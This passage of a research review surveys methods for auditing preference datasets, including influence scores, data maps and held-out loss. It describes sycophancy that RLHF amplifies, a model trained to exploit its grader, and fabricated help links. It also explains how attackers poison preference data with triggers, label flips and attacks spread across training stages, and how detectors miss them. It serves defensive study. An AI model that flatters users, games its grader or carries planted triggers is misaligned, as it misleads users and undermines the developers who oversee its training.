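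In another experiment, Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard, a separate model that classifies harmful text, told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC's influence estimates. Yet filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by WildGuard's scores. WildGuard's advantage in identifying bad advice therefore did not make it clearly better for choosing which examples to remove.

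## Can these scores find labels that reward sycophancy?

Influence scores can find some labels that reward sycophancy if the auditor already suspects sycophancy and has trusted pairs that favour non-sycophantic responses. In the main experiment on this question, a reward model's confidence identified these labels only slightly better than chance. Sycophancy is harder to detect than random error because it usually appears as a slight bias across many labels, most of which look reasonable individually.

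### A slight lean towards agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this lean in the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ got a value of +1, 0 or −1. A logistic regression then learned a weight α for each feature to predict the human label:

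probability that the annotator prefers response A = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

The regression correctly predicted the preferred response in 71.3% of unseen pairs, close to the roughly 72% achieved by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Its effect was small, as no feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Other things being equal, annotators therefore picked the response that matched the user's beliefs at most about 56% of the time. They also tended to prefer truthful responses.

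This regression does not distinguish sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The study applied this grading to Anthropic-HH, Arena and Community Alignment, which contains comparisons by annotators in five countries.

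| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, Anthropic-HH annotators chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, close to the earlier result. But much of this lean toward agreement came from cases where agreement was appropriate. The lean was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. For the same kind of invalid claim, it was 23.4 points in Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether labels reward unwarranted agreement therefore depends heavily on who labelled the data and what they were asked to judge.

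Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators do not generally prefer flattery. They also note that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward. Auditing individual labels would not fix this, because a careful reviewer would keep every one of those pairs. Even when the preference for agreement is a fault, it is hard to trace to particular examples. If annotators choose the agreeable response in 56 of 100 otherwise even pairs, that is six more than an even split, but an auditor can't tell from the data which six are the excess.

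### When training amplifies the lean

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a lean in the labels makes the trained model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user believes something false. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, and let r be the reward model's score. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(br) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The constant b sets how strongly training favours high scores. The change in the probability of agreeing is then:

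change = Cov(A, e^(br)) / E[e^(br)]

Both the covariance and the average E are over responses from the model before this training. In words, sycophancy increases exactly when agreeing responses tend to have larger values of e^(br) than correcting ones. For small b, this simplifies to a comparison of average scores:

change ≈ b × p(1 − p) × (mean score of agreeing responses − mean score of correcting responses)

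Here p is the probability of agreeing before training. Suppose p is 0.3 and every agreeing response scores 0.24 higher than every correcting one, the margin that corresponds to a 56% preference. After training, the model agrees 35% of the time with b = 1 and 83% of the time with b = 10. A slight preference for agreement in the labels can therefore make the model agree most of the time. The average scores can also be misleading under strong optimisation, because a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores may outweigh all the others.

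The gap in scores comes from mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues summarise the annotators' bias on a prompt as the average log-odds over these pairs:

B = average of log [P(annotators prefer the agreeing response) / P(annotators prefer the correcting response)]

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, the gap in mean scores is positive if and only if B is positive. Annotators can favour agreement over most corrections even when B is negative. For example, with one agreeing response and ten equally likely corrections, annotators might prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 5% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. B is then (9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10, or about −0.11, and mild optimisation would make the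 model less sycophantic.

To see how common a positive gap is, the team generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The team then sampled several responses from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. This split may explain why Sharma and colleagues earlier found that optimising responses against the preference model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

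The theory assumes perfect optimisation and unlimited data, so it predicts the direction of a change better than its size. It also implies that an auditor would need to measure B, which averages over many comparisons on one prompt. A preference dataset usually has only one or a few comparisons per prompt, so the auditor has to pool similar prompts to estimate B.

### Why low confidence is a poor clue

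A model can learn a consistent bias as a rule, which makes labels that follow it easy to predict. Suppose a reward model's margin is the difference in quality between the two responses plus w times the difference in how much they agree with the user. In one pair, the annotator chose a flattering response that was worse by 0.5, and in another, an honest correction that was better by 0.5.

| Chosen response | Quality difference | Agreement difference | Margin if w = 0.24 | Margin if w = 1 |
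|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | −0.5 | +1 | −0.26 | +0.50 |
| Correcting | +0.5 | −1 | +0.26 | −0.50 |

When the model has learned only a weak preference for agreement, the flattering pair still has the lower margin, but both margins are close to zero. With the stronger preference, the model gives the flattering label a probability of 0.62 and the honest one 0.38. An auditor who deletes low-confidence pairs would then remove the honest correction and keep the flattery, which would make the bias worse.

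Other difficulty scores depend on the same margins. If agreement is an easy feature to learn, the flattering pair's margin will turn positive early and stay positive, so the pair will have no forgetting events. Held-out loss doesn't help either, because the half of the data used for training has the same bias as the half being scored.

Influence scores can avoid this problem if the validation set favours honest responses over flattering ones. A pair that teaches the model to prefer flattery should then score as harmful even when the model easily predicts its label, although the score still shrinks as the model fits the pair.

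### An experiment with flipped labels

Min and colleagues tested this by adding sycophancy-rewarding labels to Anthropic-HH. They took 15,000 pairs from a part of the dataset with responses from more heavily tuned models, where they expected more sycophancy. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rated every response for sycophancy from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. They swapped the label if the chosen response scored below the rejected one by less than 1.5 points. This changed 4.17% of the labels, or about 626 pairs.

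They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B for four epochs. Their validation set was 171 pairs in which the chosen response had the lower sycophancy rating. They flagged the training pairs with the most harmful influence on this validation set. In a parallel experiment, they flipped 6.56% of labels to favor longer responses and used 2,629 validation pairs in which the chosen response was shorter.

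For comparison, they also scored pairs by the finished reward model's confidence in the label and by the entropy of its prediction, which measures uncertainty regardless of the label. Two other scores measured how far a pair's internal representation was from those of the validation pairs.

| Score | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy | Average precision, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
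| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.582 | 0.533 | 0.047 |

Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a random ranking would score about 0.042 for sycophancy. Influence was clearly the best score for both biases. Confidence stayed slightly above 0.5, so it did not rank the honest pairs as worse than the flattering ones. This fits the weak-rule example, since only about 4% of the labels had been flipped. But confidence was measured on the final model, which had seen each flipped label four times and may have memorised some of them. The experiment did not test forgetting counts or confidence averaged over checkpoints.

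With an AUC of 0.711, the influence method wrongly flagged 51% of the other pairs when set to catch 80% of the flipped sycophancy labels. On 15,000 pairs, a reviewer would have to read about 7,800 flagged pairs to find about 500 flipped labels, a precision of 6.4% compared with 4.2% for random selection. The same calculation for length gives a precision of 14%, compared with 6.6% for random selection. Reviewing pairs near the top of the ranking is a better use of time.

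Some of the apparent false alarms may be real faults, because some of the original labels were wrong. Only one of the four pairs with the most harmful sycophancy scores had a flipped label, but the researchers judged the chosen response sycophantic in all four. In one, a user thanks the assistant for analysing a story. The chosen response offers sympathy for the user's "unhappy experience" and suggests counselling, while the rejected one is just "You're welcome!" The researchers also had people check pairs with unaltered labels and found more errors among the top-ranked pairs than in a random sample.

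The researchers also asked GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro which response in each pair was more helpful and honest. The prompt included three worked examples in which the less sycophantic response was the right choice. At the same rate of false alarms, the influence method's recall for sycophancy was 14.8% higher than GPT-4o's and 11.9% higher than Gemini's. For length, its recall was 5.3% higher than GPT-4o's and 25.6% higher than Gemini's. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples did not help.

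An auditor who suspects sycophancy could ask a language model which response is more sycophantic, so the comparison that matters most to them is between the scores and that approach. The experiment didn't make this comparison and couldn't have made it fairly, because ratings of this kind determined which labels to flip, so the same models would find the flips almost by construction. Both judges also date from 2024. The 2026 grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 responses, although it classifies how a response treats the user's claim instead of giving a general rating.

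The flips were based on noisy sycophancy ratings. On 100 responses, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with those of two researchers, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with each other. The flips also involved only pairs whose ratings differed by less than 1.5 points, so in some pairs the two responses were probably about equally sycophantic, and the method was detecting an ordinary swapped label. A real annotator who favors flattery might produce more blatant examples, which could be easier to find, or a more consistent bias, which would make confidence less useful.

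The same ratings suggest that annotators of this part of Anthropic-HH had no strong preference for flattery. Among the 1,071 available validation pairs, the chosen response was less sycophantic in 171 and more sycophantic in 150, with equal ratings in the rest. The flips therefore created most of the bias that the experiment was designed to find. This does not necessarily contradict the lean towards agreement in the other two studies, since flattery and agreement differ.

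Influence scores need few validation pairs, with performance levelling off at about 50 for length bias and 100 for sycophancy. Which kind of response is labelled as preferred matters much more than the number of pairs. Replacing the concise validation responses with verbose ones lowered the AUC for length bias from 0.800 to 0.202, so the method ranked the flipped pairs among the most helpful. A mixture of concise and verbose responses worked less well than the concise set but still found some of the flipped pairs.

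The validation pairs should also resemble the training data. The AUC for length bias fell to 0.620 with 145 concise pairs from HelpSteer2, whose prompts come from conversations with ChatGPT and whose responses come from a newer model. Confidence does about as well and needs no validation set. Sycophancy was harder to detect than length even with matching data, so an auditor who looks for it with validation pairs from another dataset should expect weak results.

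### Searching without naming the bias

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require the auditor to suspect sycophancy beforehand. The method compares which concepts are active inside a language model when the model reads the chosen and rejected responses. It does this before any training on the preference pairs, so it doesn't use training dynamics.

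To identify concepts, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as a refusal or a passage of scripture. The team's dictionary has about 65,000 features. They trained it on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to follow instructions but had not yet gone through DPO, then applied it to Dolci Instruct DPO in four steps:

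1. Run each prompt and its two responses through the model, and record how strongly each feature activates in each text.
2. Subtract each feature's activation in the rejected response from its activation in the chosen one.
3. Group the features that tend to occur in the same prompts, and separately group the features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together.
4. For each combination of a prompt group k and a response group m, calculate how much more the labels favour m on prompts of type k than elsewhere.

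If u is a pair's average standardised difference for response group m, the last step is:

Δ(k, m) = mean of u on prompts that strongly express k − mean of u on all other prompts

Suppose the response group represents praise for the user, and its average difference is 0.9 on speculative physics questions and 0.1 elsewhere. Δ is then 0.8, so the combination will rank high on the list. A language model describes each group, and the auditor looks through the results. The auditor can find a fault this way without naming it in advance, but still has to recognise it in the results.

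Pooling similar prompts this way is suited to finding a consistent bias, because the regularity that makes biased labels easy for a reward model to learn also makes their average difference stand out. A single mistaken click would disappear in the average.

A second version of the method groups pairs by the concepts that appear in either response, regardless of which one the annotator chose, then tests whether the labels in each group favour a particular concept. It keeps only effects that point in the same direction in both halves of the data.

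Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by training the model with DPO on Dolci and comparing its responses before and after. The predicted changes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² of 0.9) in the version that starts from the responses, and 58% in the version that starts from the prompts. The prompt version, which found the sycophancy, is less reliable partly because its groups are small, often about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

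Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account of the work, reports that the sycophancy was confined to one unusual kind of prompt in the dataset, pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. The model answered these questions neutrally and factually before DPO and praised the user afterwards. When the team wrote new prompts of this kind and had GPT-5.5 rate the responses for praise, the ratings were higher after DPO. The team had expected sycophancy to increase in general, but scores on standard sycophancy tests barely moved, so an auditor who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

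The search also turned up faults that an auditor might not have thought to look for:

- Some chosen responses complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, while the rejected ones refused. After DPO, the model was easier to trick into unsafe answers.
- Some pairs favoured responses with links to help on sensitive topics. The trained model produced many more links, and almost all of those the team inspected were made up.
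- Some pairs taught the model to recognise which benchmark a question came from.
- One group rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die from the smell. The rejected responses politely declined to write it.

Δ subtracts the average difference on all other prompts, which stops a general tendency, such as longer chosen responses, from dominating the list. But if labels favoured flattery equally on every topic, the two averages would be equal and Δ would be zero. The method is therefore designed to find sycophancy that is stronger on some topics than others, and could miss the general tendency that Sharma and colleagues reported in Anthropic-HH. To detect that, an auditor would also need to look at the average difference over the whole dataset.

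Other evidence suggests that few of Dolci's labels openly reward sycophancy. Bhalla and colleagues also searched the dataset with a detector trained to recognise sycophancy and found little beyond the physics questions. Blank and colleagues searched the same data and found nothing, even though their Olmo model became more sycophantic after DPO.

The two teams used different models and tests, and the Llama model already scored high for sycophancy before DPO, which left less room for an increase. The Goodfire paper's main results show little change in general sycophancy, but an appendix says the trait emerges naturally from standard DPO training. If the Olmo result holds more widely, searching for flattering responses would not find the cause.

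Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the method into Silico, its platform for companies that train models. It argues that its approach is better than having a language model read the dataset, since that model can only guess what another model will learn. The agreement between predicted and actual changes supports the method but does not test whether it is better than that alternative. Having a current language model read the pairs would be a natural option, especially for finding something as recognisable as praise for a nonsensical theory.

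## Can these scores find examples planted by an attacker?

Scores based on how well a model predicts a pair's own label should find scattered label flips, which look like ordinary mistakes. They will probably miss planted pairs that all follow one rule, because the model learns the rule and predicts their labels easily. Influence scores can expose such pairs if the auditor has an example of the behaviour the attacker wants, but auditors usually lack one. There seems to be no published test of data maps or forgetting counts on planted preference pairs, so this answer relies partly on how the scores work and on tests on other kinds of data.

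### What each kind of planted pair should look like

An attacker might flip labels at random, flip the labels that will do the most damage, or plant pairs that reward some behaviour whenever the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger can be a fixed phrase, a tone or a whole topic. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier attacks that succeeded by planting only 0.5% of the pairs, or by flipping only 0.3% of the labels, chosen to do the most damage. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is 500 or 300 pairs.

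| Planted data | Confidence on a data map | Forgetting events | Held-out loss | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered flips | Low | Few, because the model learns them late or never | High | Harmful on most trusted validation sets |
| A few flips of clear-cut pairs | Very low | Few, for the same reason | Very high | Strongly harmful |
| Many flips of clear-cut pairs | Possibly high | Few | Possibly low | Harmful, if the validation labels are right |
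| Consistent pairs with a trigger | High once the model learns the rule | Few or none | Low if the other half of the data teaches the rule | Clearly harmful only if the validation set includes the trigger |

A trigger makes planted pairs easy to learn because nothing in the honest data contradicts them. Suppose a reward model normally scores a harmless response 2 points above a harmful one, and the planted pairs mark the harmful response as chosen whenever the trigger appears. A model trained on clean data gives these labels a margin of −2 and a probability of 0.12. Training on the planted pairs can add a bonus of 5 for harmful responses to prompts with the trigger, which raises the margin to 3 and the probability to 0.95 without changing the scores on other prompts. Labels that reward flattery are harder to learn because honest pairs on similar prompts often favour the response that corrects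 the user.

Held-out loss fails for the same reason. A random split usually puts planted pairs in both halves of the data, so a model trained on one half can learn the rule and apply it to the other, where the planted pairs have a loss of 0.05. Their loss would be 2.13 if the training half contained no planted pairs.

### Flips chosen for their effect

An attacker has the most reason to flip clear-cut pairs, because flipping them changes the model most. If only a few pairs are flipped, these should also be the easiest to find, because their losses are high.

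If an attacker flips enough labels, the model can assign low confidence to the unflipped pairs instead of the flipped ones. Suppose a model learns a single weight on quality, and the better response leads by 3 in the clear-cut pairs and by 1 in the rest. At the start of DPO, each pair pushes the weight in proportion to this lead. If the clear-cut pairs make up 30% of the data and the attacker flips them all, the total push is proportional to 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. The model learns to prefer worse responses, so it predicts every flipped label correctly and every unflipped one wrongly. An auditor who deletes the low-confidence pairs would delete the unflipped data. In this example, the reversal happens once flips of clear-cut pairs exceed about 27% of the data, whereas random flips would have to exceed 50%.

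In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) compared random flips with flips of the pairs that had the largest reward-model margins. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with several versions of DPO and tested each on clean preferences. Every version became less accurate as the share of flips rose, but the best version depended on the attack. rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed rate of random errors, did best under random flips. Under margin-based flips, Dr.DPO did well at low flip rates and their own method did best at high ones. Their method penalises large positive margins, which limits how confident the model can become about any label. They did not try to identify the flipped pairs.

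A defender can also calculate which flips would do the most damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, do this for a simplified model whose margin is linear in its parameters θ:

m = β(θ · v − b)

Here v is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and b comes from the frozen copy of the model. The gradient of a pair's loss is −β(1 − σ(m))v. Flipping the label reverses the signs of v, b and m, which makes the gradient βσ(m)v. The flip therefore changes the gradient by:

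βσ(m)v + β(1 − σ(m))v = βv

The size of this change does not depend on what the model has learned, so the defender can rank all the pairs before training. It also does not depend on which response the label favours, so the ranking does not show whether anyone flipped a label. If an attacker flips labels at random, removing the top 30% of pairs will remove only about 30% of the flips.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 pairs from SHP, using a simple model built on text embeddings. They flipped 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. In one attack, they flipped the labels of the pairs with the highest scores. Removing as many top-scoring pairs as there were flips reduced the divergence between the trained model and one trained on clean labels from 0.155 to 0.018. The defence had an advantage here because the attacker and the defender ranked the pairs by the same score.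 In another attack, the flips steered the model towards a particular target. Removal then helped much less, reducing the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118 when both models had a penalty on large parameter changes. At lower rates of flipping, removing clean data could do more harm than the attack.

### Planted pairs that models learn easily

The best evidence on consistent planted pairs comes from Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They trained two models with DPO for one epoch on Anthropic-HH, with 10% of the pairs planted. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence, and the chosen responses criticised AI when nobody had asked for an opinion. For each planted pair, they checked whether the model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

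| Model | Planted pairs with the chosen response more likely, before DPO | The same, after DPO | Unwanted behaviour on new prompts, before DPO | The same, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

These are raw probabilities, but any pair whose chosen response went from less likely than the rejected one to more likely must also have a positive implicit reward margin. At least 92% of the planted pairs in the Pythia run and 98% in the Qwen run therefore had correctly predicted labels at the last checkpoint and would not look suspicious there. Wu and colleagues report no earlier measurements, so we can't tell how quickly the models learned the pairs or where a data map would place them.

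The behaviour only partly carried over to new prompts. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because DPO trains a relative preference between two responses, so a model can learn to rank a planted response higher without becoming likely to write it. An auditor who tests the trained model on a few prompts about AI could easily underestimate how well it has learned the planted preference. Both models also improved on the helpfulness test, which would encourage a developer to keep the data.

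Before training, the models gave the planted response a lower probability than the alternative in 94% and 99% of the pairs. An auditor could therefore also look for groups of pairs on one topic where the starting model almost always gives the lower probability to the response labeled as preferred. However, the paper gives no comparable figure for honest pairs, and longer responses have lower probabilities whatever their content.

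Wu and colleagues tested a loss-based detector, but on ordinary fine-tuning data with one answer per prompt. They ranked examples by loss after two epochs, treating high loss as suspicious. The AUCs on three tasks were 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000, so almost every planted example had a lower loss than almost every clean one. Deleting the highest-loss examples would have removed clean data and left the planted examples in the dataset.

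They note that flagging low losses instead might work, and on these tasks it would have produced AUCs of 0.97 or higher. That result probably wouldn't transfer to preference data. The planted answer was always the word "negative" in one task and a refusal in another, and repetitive answers like these quickly reach a low loss. Many honest preference pairs also have low losses. If 1% of the pairs are planted and all of them fall in the half with the lowest loss, flagging that half gives a precision of 2%.

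### Influence scores need an example of the behaviour

The example with a bonus for harmful responses also shows what an influence score can detect. Give the reward model one weight for harmlessness and another for harmful responses to prompts with the trigger. A planted pair then has a feature difference of (−1, 1). An ordinary validation pair that favours the harmless response has a difference of (1, 0), and one with the trigger has (1, −1). With the identity matrix in place of the Hessian, the planted pair's scores are:

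| Stage of training | Ordinary validation pair | Validation pair with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Start, both weights 0 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| End, weights 2 and 5 | +0.006 | +0.090 |

The planted pair opposes harmlessness in general, so at the start of training it looks harmful on both the ordinary validation pair and the one with the trigger. Both scores shrink as the model fits the planted pair. By the end, the model also handles ordinary prompts well, so the score on the ordinary pair falls almost to zero, while the score on the pair with the trigger is still 16 times as large.

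An attack that generalises well should be easy to trace once the auditor has such a pair. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product of margin gradients as the influence formula to describe how a planted behaviour spreads to new prompts. Planted pairs that strongly affect new prompts with the trigger must therefore have large influence scores on those prompts, at least where the formula is accurate.

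In tests on fine-tuning data, ranking examples by influence helped find the planted ones but also flagged many that were not planted. *f-INE* added biased instructions about Joe Biden or abortion to a small instruction dataset, then measured each example's influence on test prompts about the same subject. For Biden, the top 20% of the ranking contained more than 60% of the planted examples, compared with 44% for LESS, another influence method. Random selection would find 20%. The auditor already knew which subject the attacker had chosen.

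Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, mixed 6,849 examples of bad medical advice with the same number of ordinary conversations. Each example was scored by its estimated influence on 71 harmful answers from the trained model, 67 of them to a single question about gender roles. Of the 685 examples with the highest scores, 526 were bad advice. That is a precision of 77%, compared with 50% for random selection, and a recall of 8%. If only 1% of the data were planted and the method flagged planted and ordinary examples at the same rates as before, its precision would be about 3%.

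A language model that read the examples did far better: of the 685 examples it ranked highest, 684 were planted. Bad medical advice is easy to recognise, so this comparison favours a model that reads the examples. A response that is merely critical of AI would be harder to identify as planted.

Epifano also tested whether the influence scores predicted the effect of removing groups of 685 examples. The correlation was 0.87 on the ten groups used to develop the method and −0.05 on 20 new random groups. But the true labels of the planted examples predicted the effect no better, with a correlation of 0.04, because every random group contained roughly the same amount of bad advice. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how well influence ranks individual examples.

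Another kind of audit might supply the missing example by searching the trained model for hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a suspect model with a reference trained to match its internal activity, then ranks groups of prompts by how much the two models' activity still differs. In a model trained to exploit its grader, the top-ranked group contained the prompts that disclosed how the grading worked. The signal appeared before the hidden behaviour became reliable. An auditor could use the top-ranked prompts to build validation pairs, but the method can find a trigger only if the pool of prompts contains something like it.

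The search that Bhalla and colleagues ran on Dolci might also pick out a planted topic whose labels consistently favour one kind of response.

### Detector tests on planted preference pairs

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) provides the closest test of a margin-based detector, though on models that generate images. Planted pairs made up 2% of the preference data. Their chosen images contained changes that were too slight for people to notice but affected how a reward model scored them. For the audit, the team trained a reward model on clean pairs and flagged planted pairs by their unusually low margins. This method is close to ranking pairs by held-out loss from a trusted model.

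| Score | AUC | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 5% false alarms | Precision at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Score of the chosen image alone | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| Distance of the chosen image from clean images | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% | 8.9% |
| Distance of the pair's difference from clean differences | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% | 2.1% |

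The last column assumes that 2% of the audited pairs are planted, so flagging pairs at random would give a precision of 2%. The margin does slightly worse than random at this threshold, despite its AUC of 0.670. It separates planted from clean pairs a little on average, but the planted pairs do not have the most extreme scores, which are the ones an auditor would check. Even the best result may be too favourable, because the planted and clean images came from different generators and the detector may have picked up on that difference.

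The margin does badly partly because the labels are correct. Annotators preferred the planted image in 92% of the pairs without any prompting. When the team asked them to look for anomalies, they flagged one pair in 120, so checking by hand would have missed the attack too. An attacker has less room to hide changes in text, so human reviewers may do better on language data.

*The Alignment Illusion* reports recall at fixed false-alarm rates, which many evaluations leave out. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of filters for planted documents in systems that look up text before answering, and 12 gave no false-alarm rate at the threshold they used. It also found that removing a single cue from the test documents could make a filter's decisions much worse while its AUC stayed high. The repetitive planted answers in Wu and colleagues' test may be such a cue.

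For text, Dutta and colleagues tested existing filters on a version of Anthropic-HH in which 10% of the pairs were planted. The trigger was angry language in violent requests, and the chosen responses complied with those requests. Without a filter, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful responses to 75.8% of requests with new angry phrases. Spectral signatures, which remove examples with outlying internal representations, lowered this to 72.5%, and activation clustering, which looks for a separate group among the representations, to 75.2%. Neither method uses training dynamics, but the results show that planted pairs can share a consistent pattern without standing out as a group.

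The team also had GPT-5.2 read the data. It found more of the planted examples and raised fewer false alarms as the team told it more about the trigger, so this method also depends on knowing what to look for. Newer models may need less help.

### Attacks spread over several training stages

An audit limited to the preference data can miss the other half of an attack. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted examples both in the fine-tuning data that teaches a model to follow instructions and in the preference data that comes next. They measured how often the final model complied with harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. These are the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

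| Planted share of refusal examples in fine-tuning | Planted share of preference pairs | Harmful compliance after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

The 0.5% of refusal examples in the last row is about 23 of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples. With so few, clean DPO made the model look safe, but the planted examples still made the later attack more effective. The model learned the behaviour faster than when all the planted data was in the preference set. Planted preference pairs may therefore look even easier to learn after an earlier attack, and their influence scores would leave out the fine-tuning examples that prepared the model for the later one.

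Planting 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself when training used a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. The attack succeeded on the larger models when it also included planted fine-tuning data. A developer who tests each dataset separately could therefore approve both.

Clean preference training does not always hide an earlier attack. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), DPO on 10,000 pairs of mathematical solutions lowered an attack's success rate but left it above 50%. This result may differ from that of Sanderson and colleagues because their preference pairs were about harmful requests and directly opposed the planted behaviour.

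Testing a suspicious subset by itself can also mislead an auditor. In some of the fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), planted examples produced the unwanted behaviour only when the training set also contained clean data, so training a model on the planted examples alone would not have revealed it.

### Records of where the pairs came from

Some defences do not depend on how the model learns each pair. If a dataset records who wrote each prompt and who labelled it, an auditor who finds one planted pair can check everything else from the same contributor. Many preference datasets lack this information.

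Capping each contributor's share of a dataset limits how much one attacker can plant. Roughly 20 workers supplied most of Anthropic-HH, each contributing about 4% of it on average. Sanderson and colleagues reached 100% compliance through DPO alone with half that share. A 1% cap would prevent a single account from planting that much, but several accounts could still do it together, and one account could still carry out the 0.5% attack that *SAFER* cites.

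These records would also make held-out loss more useful. An auditor could train on every source except one and score the pairs from the source left out, instead of splitting the data at random. If only that source contains the planted rule, the model can't learn it from the others, so the planted pairs should have a high loss. Pairs from an honest source could also have a high loss, because sources differ in topic and taste, so an auditor would need to read the high-loss pairs before deciding whether to delete them.

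## How many flagged examples are really wrong, compared with checking by hand?

People judged that about half of the pairs an influence score ranked as most harmful were mislabeled, compared with an eighth to a third of randomly chosen pairs. These figures come from a survey by Min and colleagues, the most direct comparison so far on preference data. The figure of about half applies only to the top of the ranking, and precision is lower further down. Both figures also depend on the reviewers, who often disagree.

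### Rereading flagged pairs

For this survey, Min and colleagues repeated their length and sycophancy experiments with the original Anthropic-HH labels. For each experiment, they took the 100 training pairs with the most harmful influence scores and drew another 100 at random from the same 15,000. The validation pairs again had short chosen responses in the length experiment and less sycophantic ones in the sycophancy experiment.

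Four people, including two who wrote the paper, reread the pairs. They saw the responses in shuffled order without the original label, and either picked the more helpful and honest one or called it a tie. A label counts as wrong in the table if they preferred the rejected response.

| Validation set | 100 pairs | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chosen responses | Most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
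| Short chosen responses | Random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Less sycophantic chosen responses | Most harmful | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Less sycophantic chosen responses | Random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Samples of 100 leave a lot of uncertainty. In the length survey, flagged pairs were 3.6 times as likely as random ones to be mislabeled, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 6. In the sycophancy survey, the ratio was 1.7, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.3. The sycophancy ranking had higher precision, but its advantage over random selection was smaller because so many of the random pairs were also mislabeled.

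The gap between the two random samples, 13% and 33%, is too large to be due to chance, so Anthropic-HH doesn't have a single error rate. Excluding ties, the reviewers disputed 16% of the labels in the first sample and 36% in the second. The second figure is close to the 37% of cases in which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers. The responses in the second sample came from more heavily tuned models and may be harder to tell apart, although the reviewers marked fewer of those pairs as ties.

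Some of the flagged labels are plainly wrong. In one pair, a user is locked out of their car. The chosen response recommends an app for finding a jump-start, while the rejected one suggests calling the manufacturer's roadside assistance number. Other flagged labels are a matter of taste. In a pair from the sycophancy survey, a user says they have checked the assistant's answer about which of two banks is older. The chosen response thanks them enthusiastically, and the rejected one politely offers more help.

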